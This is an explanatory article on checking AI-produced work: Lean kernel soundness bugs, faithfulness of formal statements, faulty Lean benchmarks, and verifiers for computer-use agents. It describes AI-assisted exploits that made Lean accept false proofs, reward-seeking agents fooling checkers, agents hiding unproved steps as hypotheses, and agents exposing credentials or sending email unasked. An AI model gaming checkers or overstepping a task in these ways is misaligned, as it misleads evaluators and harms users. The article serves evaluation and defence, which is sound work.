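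SafeVerify rejected seven submissions that AXLE and Comparator accepted. Lean had given private helper lemmas different internal names in the two files, and SafeVerify treated them as missing. If the other two checkers' acceptances were correct, SafeVerify's false negative rate was about 12% (7 of 58).

The two strict checkers also nearly agreed on *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), an earlier benchmark of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. SafeVerify accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions, and Comparator, which was then run on all the model's submissions, accepted 144. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources.

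The replay is still worth keeping despite the perfect agreement between AXLE and Comparator, because the requests were ordinary traffic. Xin and colleagues point out that someone can deliberately craft an invalid proof that AXLE accepts. They recommend AXLE for cooperating users and the stricter tools for untrusted code. A model in training that earns a reward for each acceptance is hard to count as a cooperating user. A reasonable compromise is to use AXLE, which is faster, while the agent is working and Comparator for any result that someone will report.

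### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A single flaw can make every statement provable if it allows a proof of `False`, a Lean statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. Between July and September 2026, people found several such flaws, mostly with the help of AI.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on July 22. Lean's release notes played down its importance. An attacker could use it only through a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

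The second bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has proved or disproved it. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) notes that Lean reported that it depended on no axioms. It also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

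On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, and Joachim Breitner reviewed it before they merged it, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The corrected version, 4.32.2, is also dated July 28 in Lean's release notes.

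The kernel had dropped part of one kind of type definition before checking it. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, would have caught the error, but Kumar's code sent the definition directly to the kernel. That check was in place in nanoda, but a different one was missing. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's fix came out a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

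Comparator would not have stopped the false disproof, because it replays proofs through the same faulty kernel, but an up-to-date version of nanoda, an independent kernel, would have. Another independent kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had carried over that part of the official code.

More fixes followed in August, after Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three ways to prove `False` that he had found using the company's internal models. The release notes for Lean 4.33.1 list the fixes, and the notes for Lean 4.34.0, released on September 14, describe them in more detail. The table shows which checks would have caught each fault. In the table, "Comparator" means Comparator with only Lean's own kernel.

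| Fixed on | Fault | Comparator | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Unchecked variables in one kind of definition | Not affected | Not stated |
| July 28 | Unchecked part of a type definition (the Collatz case) | Fooled | Catches it; an older version accepted Kumar's proof through a separate bug |
| August 10 | Kernel failed to recognise some types as propositions | Fooled | Recommended as protection |
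| August 10 | Two faults, in the module system and in internal names | Not affected | Not stated |
| August 21 | Result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Fooled on replay | Catches both known exploits |
| August 21 | Kernel misjudged whether something was a proposition | Not stated | Fooled |
| August 21 | Memory corruption when a counter overflowed | Not stated | Not affected |

The evidence on replay for the comparison fault comes from a public arena where the developers run competing kernels on difficult cases. According to the arena's page, Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, the official kernel in versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 repeated its mistake when it replayed the proof. It would be unwise to assume that Comparator was safe from the two faults for which the notes don't mention it, since its verdict relies on the same kernel.

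Bugs in code outside the kernel can also make Lean's results unreliable. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company's researchers got Lean to display a check mark beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They exploited an error in how Lean splits up text, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and they stress that the kernel's rules were not at fault. Lean's official Linux releases had also used an old arithmetic library with bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases. Kernels that don't use that library would catch those errors.

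### How conclusive an accepted proof is

Adamczewski and Bloom call an accepted proof "definitive rather than evidence", fairly contrasting it with benchmarks that accept a formula because it matches a number to many decimal places. But they also list the kernel among the things that must still be trusted, and the summer's bugs show how much an accepted proof depends on it.

Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that one valid proof is enough to show that a theorem is provable. But no number of correct verdicts can show that a kernel never accepts an invalid proof, because that claim covers every possible input. The kernel's soundness would itself need a proof, which they say nobody has supplied for the current kernel.

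The danger is small for someone checking honest work. Selsam's three faults all required deliberately constructed input, and ordinary source code could not trigger the Collatz bug. A combinatorics agent that makes a mistake will almost certainly produce something that the kernel rejects. The danger is greater with an agent that searches for any way to get a proof accepted, since AI systems have now helped to find most of these holes. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying "This is going to keep happening" about the Collatz case.

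The developers have responded with quick fixes, extra internal checks and a promise to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. In slides from June, before any of these bugs came to light, Lean's developers had already argued for using several kernels, because disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The bugs found over the summer partly support this argument. Nanoda offered some protection against each fault in the table known to fool Comparator. When nanoda itself accepted a bad proof in August, the developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected it.

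But a second kernel adds less protection if it shares code with the first. Even if their code is separate, we can't multiply their failure rates as we would for random errors, because an attacker can look for one proof that exploits a bug in each, as Kumar's did.

Two other approaches that Kang and Kim mention are proving the kernel correct and keeping it small enough for people to check. Kumar helped write Candle, a proof checker with its own correctness proof, and he used the Collatz stunt to promote a company that relies on Candle. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

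Reviewers can also look at how a proof works. Those who reviewed Kumar's code, including Claude, could see that it cheated, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026). That post sets out a wager on whether a false proof of this kind will survive both AI and human review within a year. A reviewer can spot warning signs without following the mathematics. For example, a combinatorics proof has little reason to send declarations directly to the kernel.

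An evaluator should treat an acceptance as conclusive for an ordinary proof, but only as very strong evidence when the submitter had both the skill and a motive to cheat. In the second case, it makes sense to also run a current version of nanoda, and to save the source code and the trusted statement so that anyone can repeat the check when the next kernel fix comes out. Brossard gives the same advice about rechecking to organisations that use Lean for security work.

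### What human referees cost and what they can read

Most mathematics still relies on referees, who rarely check every step. Gloeckle and colleagues cite a description of refereeing as becoming convinced that a paper's methods are strong enough to prove its main results.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' unpublished research, shows how much work thorough refereeing takes. In its second round, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and sent the 39 resulting proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, to thirty expert referees. Two or three referees judged each proof in a double-blind process, for a total of between 78 and 117 reports. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. To test another system, the organisers would have to find referees for a new set of proofs.

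Comparator takes a minute or two of computing time to check a typical submission, and repeating the check costs almost nothing. But someone first has to write the proof in Lean. RepoProver cost about $300 per target, even though the textbook already contained the proofs. Formal checking therefore moves most of the work from the referee to the author, which suits an evaluator who wants to compare many agents.

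Referees can read mathematics that Lean can't yet express. A problem is suitable for FrontierMath Erdős only if the evaluator can state it using Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and perhaps a few short definitions. Even then, an agent may find a correct argument and fail because the argument relies on a well-known result that a referee would let it cite but that Mathlib lacks.

Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that stating most modern research in Lean would require formalizing 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At RepoProver's price, that would cost $100 million to $1 billion, although they think the price could fall by a factor of three to ten even without better models.

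First Proof's referees also assessed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions when a proof had a flaw. Comparator rejects a proof with one repairable gap just as it rejects one that is entirely wrong. But referees can disagree about which flaws are minor, and Adamczewski and Bloom regard the referees' judgements as subjective.

Referees may have to rely on formal checking in many cases because of the volume of AI-written mathematics. Kang and Kim describe OpenAI's release in October 2026 of more than 700 manuscripts from an unreleased model. With at least two referees each, these would need over 1,400 reports. Many come with Lean proofs, and for those a referee could let the kernel check the proof and concentrate on what the theorem states.

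## Checking that a formal statement means what was intended

Once the kernel has accepted a proof, someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one the mathematician intended. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal statement it should express. Lean can't test this, because the informal statement isn't part of the code.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

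Lean accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem never_negative (n : Nat) : n - 5 ≥ 0 := by
  omega
```

In ordinary mathematics, this would mean that subtracting 5 from a natural number never gives a negative result, which is false for 3. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and the theorem is true. Even Comparator would accept the proof if the evaluator's trusted copy contained the same line.

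Lean functions must return a value for every input, so the library assigns convenient default values where a function would normally be undefined. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) warns that dividing by zero gives zero, and so does taking the square root of −1. An agent that copies a textbook formula into Lean can therefore change its meaning without getting an error message.

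A bad translation can also make a hard problem easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly short proof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the formal statement.

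### The implication test

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) compare a formal statement with its source by asking whether each implies the other, and reach one of three verdicts. The examples here are invented and use the source statement "the sum of any two even integers is even".

| Does the formal statement imply the source? | Does the source imply the formal statement? | Verdict | Example of a formal statement |
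|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful | If m and n are even integers, m + n is even |
| Yes | No | Stronger | If m and n are both even or both odd, m + n is even |
| No | Yes or no | Different | If m and n are even and positive, m + n is even |

A stronger theorem is acceptable, because proving it also proves the source. "Different" covers weaker theorems as well as unrelated ones. If an agent adds a hypothesis, the theorem becomes weaker because it applies to fewer cases, though the extra condition may make it look stronger.

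In strict logic, any two true statements imply each other, so a judge can't apply the test mechanically to proved theorems. Meek and colleagues therefore also require the two statements to be similar in meaning. They count assumptions in the surrounding text as part of the source, since a textbook may state only at the start of a chapter that all functions are continuous.

Meek and colleagues use the same three verdicts for definitions, but only a "faithful" definition is safe. A definition of "prime" that left out 2 would let an agent prove that every prime is odd. For disproofs, the original statement must imply the formal one. If an agent disproves a formal conjecture that is stronger than the original, the original may still be true.

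### An audit of three repositories

Meek and colleagues applied the test to three sets of agent-written Lean code in June 2026. One was from their own project, OpenMath, which produced Lean versions of 96 of the 175 statements in a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject Mathlib covers very little. The other two were RepoProver's combinatorics textbook and the output of M2F, a system that had translated analysis textbooks.

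They paired each informal statement with its Lean counterpart, removed the proof, and had language models judge the pair in two ways. In the direct check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read both statements and any surrounding prose. In the round trip, DeepSeek translated the Lean code back into English without seeing the textbook, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compared the translation with the original.

| Repository | Statements judged directly | Faithful | Stronger | Different | Different by round trip | Agreement between routes |
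|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath | 95 | 54% | 4% | 42% | 40% | 72.6% |
| M2F | 1,864 | 73% | 2% | 25% | 26% | 74.7% |
| RepoProver | 1,438 | 82% | 1% | 18% | 19% | 78.4% |

RepoProver's code contained no extra axioms, and its only remaining `sorry`s were five deliberate placeholders for exercises. The usual mechanical checks would not have flagged any of the 253 statements that the direct judge marked as different.

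The two routes give very similar totals, which Meek and colleagues take as some protection against a judge's quirks. But both judges accepted most statements, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published totals, is roughly 0.43 for OpenMath, 0.33 for M2F and 0.28 for RepoProver. So the routes often picked out different statements. They also weren't fully independent, because DeepSeek took part in both. The audit is therefore better evidence that many statements diverge than of which ones do.

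Two of the researchers checked ten of the direct judge's acceptances on OpenMath and ten of its verdicts of "different". They agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the other verdicts. If 80% of all the judge's "different" verdicts on OpenMath were correct, the repository's divergence would be about 34% rather than 42%. Ten acceptances are too few to show that the judge rarely misses a fault, and the sample didn't include the other two repositories.

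Both of the judge's mistakes came from a convention in Mathlib. The textbook calls a matrix A power-bounded if the size of Aⁿ never exceeds some constant C. The Lean definition takes the bound as an input, so `PowerBounded M a` means that M bounds the powers of a. The textbook's property is then "there is an M such that `PowerBounded M a`". The judge treated M as an extra requirement and marked the definition as different, but the experts considered it faithful.

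The judge also had trouble when an agent removed unnecessary hypotheses. The Lean version of Theorem 523A omitted three conditions that the identity didn't need, so the verdict should have been "stronger", but the judge returned "different". Meek and colleagues call "different" correct at one point, but later list removed hypotheses among the things the judge has trouble with.

For 1,834 of the 1,864 M2F statements, the informal text came from M2F's own comments in the code, because the released files didn't include the textbook. If M2F made the same mistake in the comment and the code, the judge would rate the statement faithful. The 25% figure therefore mostly measures whether M2F's code matches its own comments.

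Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath did worse than RepoProver because Mathlib covers little of OpenMath's subject. Another possible reason is that RepoProver had a reviewer agent compare statements with the textbook before each merge, while OpenMath's evaluator scored progress.

### How the statements diverged

Theorem 550A in the numerical textbook concerns doubly companion matrices, a special kind of n × n matrix, for every size n. The agent proved seven theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. All seven follow from the textbook's theorem, but together they don't prove it, because they leave out every matrix of size 8 or more. The judge correctly marked the result as different.

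The judge's instructions could have excused it, though. They allow several Lean theorems to split the cases of one textbook theorem, which is reasonable when one covers negative numbers and another covers the rest. But a set that covers only some of the cases also gets the middle score, which the audit counts as acceptable. This can't have hidden many faults, since the direct judge gave the middle score to at most 4% of statements in any repository.

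The Lean version of Theorem 514A assumes a bound on the size of a matrix, which the textbook version does not. Anyone using the theorem must first prove that bound, which may be a large part of the work. An agent that can't finish a proof can often turn the missing step into a hypothesis, so that the result contains no `sorry` even though the step is still unproved.

However, an agent may add a hypothesis to a theorem because the textbook omitted it. In Shum (2026), *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, an agent working through a probability textbook found that a theorem about integrals was false as written, and produced a counterexample. The theorem lacked a condition that was assumed elsewhere in the book. A correct Lean version must differ from the printed statement, so someone has to decide whether to correct the code or the book.

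The most common fault in the sample was an incomplete translation. For example, Definition 312A introduces three related quantities (elementary, internal and derivative weights) through four equations, but the Lean code defines only the derivative weights. A progress count of textbook items with a Lean counterpart would still include this definition.

### Lemmas about a broken definition

A faulty definition affects every theorem that uses it, not just one result. RepoProver's agents had this problem with the Bender–Knuth involution, whose definition takes up five pages of the combinatorics textbook.

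The involution acts on a tableau, a grid of numbers in which rows never decrease from left to right and columns strictly increase from top to bottom. For a chosen number k, it swaps the number of k's with the number of (k + 1)'s, and applying it twice restores the original tableau. If a k has a k + 1 directly below it, the two are matched and don't change. All other k's and (k + 1)'s are free, and the involution swaps their counts within each row. For example, a row with two free k's and five free (k + 1)'s becomes a row with five free k's and two free (k + 1)'s.

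Gloeckle and colleagues found that agents had written two definitions for two different theorems. Both were wrong, and they weren't equivalent to each other. One left out the matching and changed every entry it could. The other included the matching but changed the wrong (k + 1)'s, starting from the right of the row instead of the left. For a row of free entries 1, 2, 2, the correct result is 1, 1, 2. Changing the rightmost 2 gives 1, 2, 1, which isn't a valid row.

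Both remained for a while because the kernel accepts any valid proof about any definition. Prover agents proved the lemmas that happened to be true of the broken definition. When a lemma was false, they left comments, opened issues and even gave counterexamples, but didn't trace the problem back to the definition. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect their prompts made the agents focus too narrowly on the next proof. Reviewers also resisted changes that would break existing code, and this protected lemmas that agents had already proved using the wrong definition.

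Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*. An agent left out a condition on variables that came at the end of a long definition of a logical rule. Lean accepted the rule, although it allowed invalid inferences. Agents then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A person eventually found the missing condition.

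### Faulty problems in Lean benchmarks

The same mistakes appear in the tests that researchers use to compare provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used sets of Lean problems: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Their programs searched for risky patterns, such as division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and for theorems with counterexamples or impossible hypotheses.

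The programs produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the datasets, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. A machine could certify the fault in 398 of those warnings. These numbers don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings are harmless. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the certified faults, and nearly all of its faults came from declaring axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

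Other faults can be found only by someone reading the statement. A ProofNet exercise about vector spaces omits the condition that the space has finite dimension. The Lean version of an inequality problem leaves out the question of when the two sides are equal. An early CombiBench problem required that no smaller number be a period of a sequence, but one value, presumably zero, always counted as a period. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a prover could derive any conclusion from it.

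In one ProverBench problem, the source is wrong. It gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For example, x = 1 and y = 4 is a solution with u = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. Even a perfect translation into Lean would therefore have been impossible to prove, and the actual Lean version also leaves out the definition of u.

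Faulty statements can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the faults were corrected by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The original problems had been impossible to solve, so they had only lowered the scores. In ProofNet, by contrast, many faulty statements were too easy, and pass rates fell after people repaired them.

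### Ways to check a statement, and their costs

The most reliable remedy is for an expert to read the final theorems and every definition they depend on. Gloeckle and colleagues expect this to be a few dozen lines for a typical research paper. That is plausible when most definitions come from Mathlib, where many people have already used and examined them, but less plausible when the agents built the theory themselves. In the logic textbook that Feng and colleagues formalized without relying on Mathlib, one lemma depends on 79 declarations from 11 textbook items.

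The experts on their project spent about six person-months on 341 textbook items, or about three working hours per item. In that time they raised more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. At the same rate, RepoProver's 340 targets would also take about six person-months.

Model judges are much cheaper, and Meek's round trip lets people who don't read Lean help by comparing two English statements. But back-translation can hide a fault. For example, a translator may render `n - 5` as "n minus 5", which hides the difference between Lean's natural-number subtraction and ordinary subtraction. The method is better suited to finding missing parts and extra hypotheses.

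Direct judges give many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems. It caught 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right, compared with eight out of ten for Meek's judge. The gap may be partly because GPT-5.2 had to consider six kinds of error for each problem, so "no fault" was usually the right answer and there were many chances for a false alarm. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using models to pick out suspicious statements and leaving the decision to people.

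Test lemmas work well for exposing bad definitions. The developers prove facts that any correct definition must satisfy, and also try to prove things that should be false. For the Bender–Knuth involution, one test is that the result is always a valid tableau. One of the broken definitions would have failed this test on the row 1, 2, 2. The agents did find counterexamples themselves, so a failed test has to stop work on anything that depends on the definition. Feng and colleagues make this part of their process by looking for flaws in each declaration before agents prove theorems from it, although their checks still missed the condition on variables.

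A test lemma is particularly useful when it shows that a new definition is equivalent to an established one. Shum calls such results bridges. The probability project proves that the textbook's integral agrees with Mathlib's before using Mathlib's theorems about it. Such a proof covers every input, while examples can cover only a few. This method doesn't work for a new concept with no counterpart in the library.

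Another case from the same project shows why someone still has to read the result. An early definition of variance compiled but didn't require the underlying averages to exist. In Lean, an average that doesn't exist still has a default value, so the definition would have returned a number anyway. The repaired version requires proof that the mean and variance exist. Shum reviews every statement against the textbook after the build succeeds, and treats the review as out of date if the source, the statement or a relevant helper changes.

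Publishing the informal and formal statements side by side, as RepoProver does on its website, takes little effort and saves readers from searching the whole repository. It only helps if someone qualified reads the pages. A sensible order is to run the automatic checkers first, then use model judges to rank what remains, and reserve the experts' time for the main theorems and the definitions behind them.

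### OpenAI's Lean-backed results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. The company took responsibility for their correctness.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a technology company's blog post, describes the repository. The main files contain no `sorry` and use only the standard axioms, and the repository includes files for rechecking the proofs with Comparator. A list names the twelve main theorems and where to find them, so a reader can start with twelve statements instead of 249 pages. They will also need to check any definitions that don't come from Mathlib. The list gives the review status as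 "agent-reviewed", and noze noted on the day of the release that peer review hadn't begun.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's written paper with its Lean code. Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean result, so the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

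This probably doesn't undermine the solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Only the final theorem and its definitions have to be faithful to establish that someone has solved the problem, but every lemma in the paper also has to match to establish that the paper is correct.

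On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group hadn't endorsed the findings.

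Readers found errors in the manuscripts. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three on October 7 over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and worries mainly about the proofs that have no Lean version. That worry is reasonable, because Lean's kernel would catch a sign error in a formal proof. Someone still needs to read the statements of the formalized results to check that they mean what was intended.

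For a well-known conjecture, a reader can compare the Lean statement with the published one, but that may not be possible for every result. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. The only informal statement of such a problem may be in the model's own manuscript, and comparing the Lean statement with that would have the same weakness as judging M2F against its own comments.

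Checking the formal statements would not take an enormous effort. If each family has one main result, there are about 156 statements to check (42% of 372). At three hours each, an expert could read them in about twelve weeks. It would probably take longer in practice, because the results come from many fields and few people know both the field and Lean, but it would still be far less work than refereeing all the proofs. Until someone checks the statements, the October Lean files establish only that the formal theorems are true.

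## Checking browser and desktop tasks

When an agent changes an order or edits a spreadsheet, the evaluator has to check the result without a formal proof. If the evaluator controls the website or computer, a program can read the orders, files and settings after the run. On someone else's live website, the evaluator usually can't read this data and has to judge from the screenshots that the harness saved during the run.

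### Writing a check of the final state

WebArena gives agents tasks on copies of websites that the evaluator hosts. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that uses the same scoring method, describes three kinds of check. The first compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by requiring an exact match, searching for the reference text inside the answer, or using a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. The second compares the URL where the agent finished with the expected URL. The third opens a page after the run, reads a chosen part of it, and compares the text with what a successful agent would have left there.

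Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address on order 187 to 4 Elm Street. An invented check of the third kind could look like this:

```python
page = open_page("/orders/187")
address = page.find("#delivery-address").text
passed = "4 Elm Street" in address
```

A check that looks for the text "4 Elm Street" in an order's address rejects "4 Elm St.", which is the same address, but accepts "14 Elm Street" because it contains the expected text. The check would also pass an agent that updated this order correctly but changed the address on all the other orders too.

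Some of these errors are easy to fix. *TimeWarp* (2026), another test of web agents, standardizes answers before comparing them, so that capital letters, spacing and accents don't matter and "thirteen" counts as 13. It also matches only whole words, so "10" doesn't match "100", and this would catch the wrong house number here. But "St." would still fail unless the designer had anticipated this abbreviation.

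OSWorld applies the same idea to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a desktop and ordinary applications. After the run, each task's own code fetches a file, a setting or some application data and compares it with the expected result.

### Correct work that the checks reject

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 using the recorded actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run that the models had labelled differently.

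| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Task impossible or broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WorkArena (records in a business application) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly identified the five posts among the top ten in a books forum that recommended a single book, but the check rejected its answer. OSWorld's checks missed valid solutions that the designers hadn't foreseen. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, so no agent could succeed. Agents in AssistantBench ran into search engines that had stopped working or that required visitors to prove they were human.

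In total, 16 of the 150 failures (10.7%) were correct work. This is the share of rejections that were wrong, whereas a false negative rate is the share of correct work that was rejected. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 OSWorld tasks, all of them correctly, and 14% of its 50 failures are mistakes by the checker, as in the sample. The checker has then wrongly rejected 7 of 57 real successes, a false negative rate of about 12%.

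The samples are small, and the labels are uncertain. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, Claude put the share of wrong verdicts at 7.7%, while one of the human groups put it at 20.2%. With screenshots, the two models identified 14 and 10 cases of correct work that a checker had rejected, but without screenshots they identified only 8 and 6. Checker errors are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only text logs.

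Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passes, so their audit couldn't find bad work that the checks had accepted. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), which uses a smaller version of WebArena, reviewers also examine only the failures. They sensibly change a failure to a success only if the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements and a known limitation of the checker explains the rejection. They give no credit for actions the agent planned but never carried out, and they trust the state of the website over the agent's notes. But correcting failures without checking passes can only raise the score. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's text matching also accepted wrong answers, so a fair audit needs a sample of both passes and failures.

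WebArena Verified is a revised version of the WebArena benchmark. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the developers of WebArena Verified audited the tasks and reference answers and replaced the evaluators with ones that always give the same verdict on the same evidence. One of the new evaluators checks whether the browser sent a particular network request, which can show that an agent submitted a form after filling it in.

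The drawback of this fix is that it requires the agent to complete the task in a particular way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests an agent that changes records through a site's programming interface, so it never sends the browser request. To compare this agent fairly with a browser agent, the researchers built a common harness that keeps WebArena's checks of the answer and the final state.

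### Side effects that the checks miss

A program that reads one order or one file can't detect damage anywhere else. *SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to change the permissions of some files. The screenshots didn't show which files it had affected, but a later inspection of the computer showed that the agent had also let every user read hidden databases of login credentials. In another run, the user asked the agent only to add recipients to an email, but it also clicked Send.

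*OSWorld 2.0* checks for side effects in some tasks. In one task, an agent could upload a project to a code-hosting site but expose a secret access key that someone had left in one of the files. Someone who checked only that the upload had worked would have no reason to look for the key.

Chen and colleagues built SCOUT, a verifier that works in two stages. One model reads the task and the agent's actions and lists possible harms. A second model then uses the list to inspect files, settings and screens. Chen and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unsafe runs that the verifier catches.

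On AutoElicit-Bench, a set of ordinary computer tasks that can lead to unintended harm, SCOUT scored 75.4 out of 100, while a judge that only read screenshots scored 69.1. Two verifiers that could inspect the computer but were built to check task completion scored 38.9 and 29.4 with the same model. When Chen and colleagues merged SCOUT's two stages into one prompt, its score fell to 53.1. Access to the computer seems to help little with side effects unless the verifier first works out what might have gone wrong.

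The comparison isn't exact, because each verifier with access to the computer judged a new set of runs. The safety labels also came from the benchmark's automatic evaluator, so the scores measure agreement with an evaluator that can also make mistakes.

### VeriCUA: exploring before judging

Writing a check by hand for every task is slow, and a model that writes one without seeing the application may look in the wrong place. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, have a model explore the computer first. VeriCUA starts after the agent has stopped and proceeds as follows:

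1. It finds out which applications are installed and where they keep their data.
2. It turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and marks each as mandatory or optional. If the user asked for a saved note, the note must exist and contain the right text. The folder where the application keeps its notes is only a place to look.
3. It chooses checks that can't change anything, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a screenshot. Each result helps it decide what to check next.
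4. Fixed rules turn the findings into a verdict. A stored file, database entry or setting can confirm a requirement, and two separate checks must contradict a requirement before VeriCUA marks it as unmet. The agent's own claim is never enough. One unmet mandatory requirement means failure, and success requires all of them. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, VeriCUA abstains.

In one phone task, the user wanted a single video, but the agent recorded three clips. VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store. The two verifiers that Sun and colleagues compared it with both accepted the run.

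They tested all three on 361 OSWorld runs, using Gemini 3 Flash throughout. The false negative rates here come from the published recall figures.

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-model judge that sees the final screenshot | 27.9% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Checking program that a model writes for each task | 25.9% | 21.9% | 100% |
| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% | 78% |

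The table counts abstentions as failures, which explains almost all of VeriCUA's missed successes. The published percentages imply 46 missed successes, of which about 42 were abstentions and only about four were wrong rejections. Its explicit rejections were therefore very reliable, but its acceptances were less so, since OSWorld's own checks marked 28 of about 142 as failures.

Counting abstentions as failures also makes the false positive rate look somewhat lower. If we exclude them, VeriCUA accepted about 17% of the real failures on which it gave a verdict.

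But the "real failures" here are runs that OSWorld's checks rejected. Sun and colleagues report that OSWorld was wrong in about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 supposed false positives, which is plausible given how often Dong's audit found the same fault. If we correct those 18 labels, VeriCUA accepted 10 of about 183 failures, or 5.5%. It would be unfair to compare this figure with the vision judge's 27.9%, because nobody rechecked the vision judge's acceptances, and some of those were probably right too.

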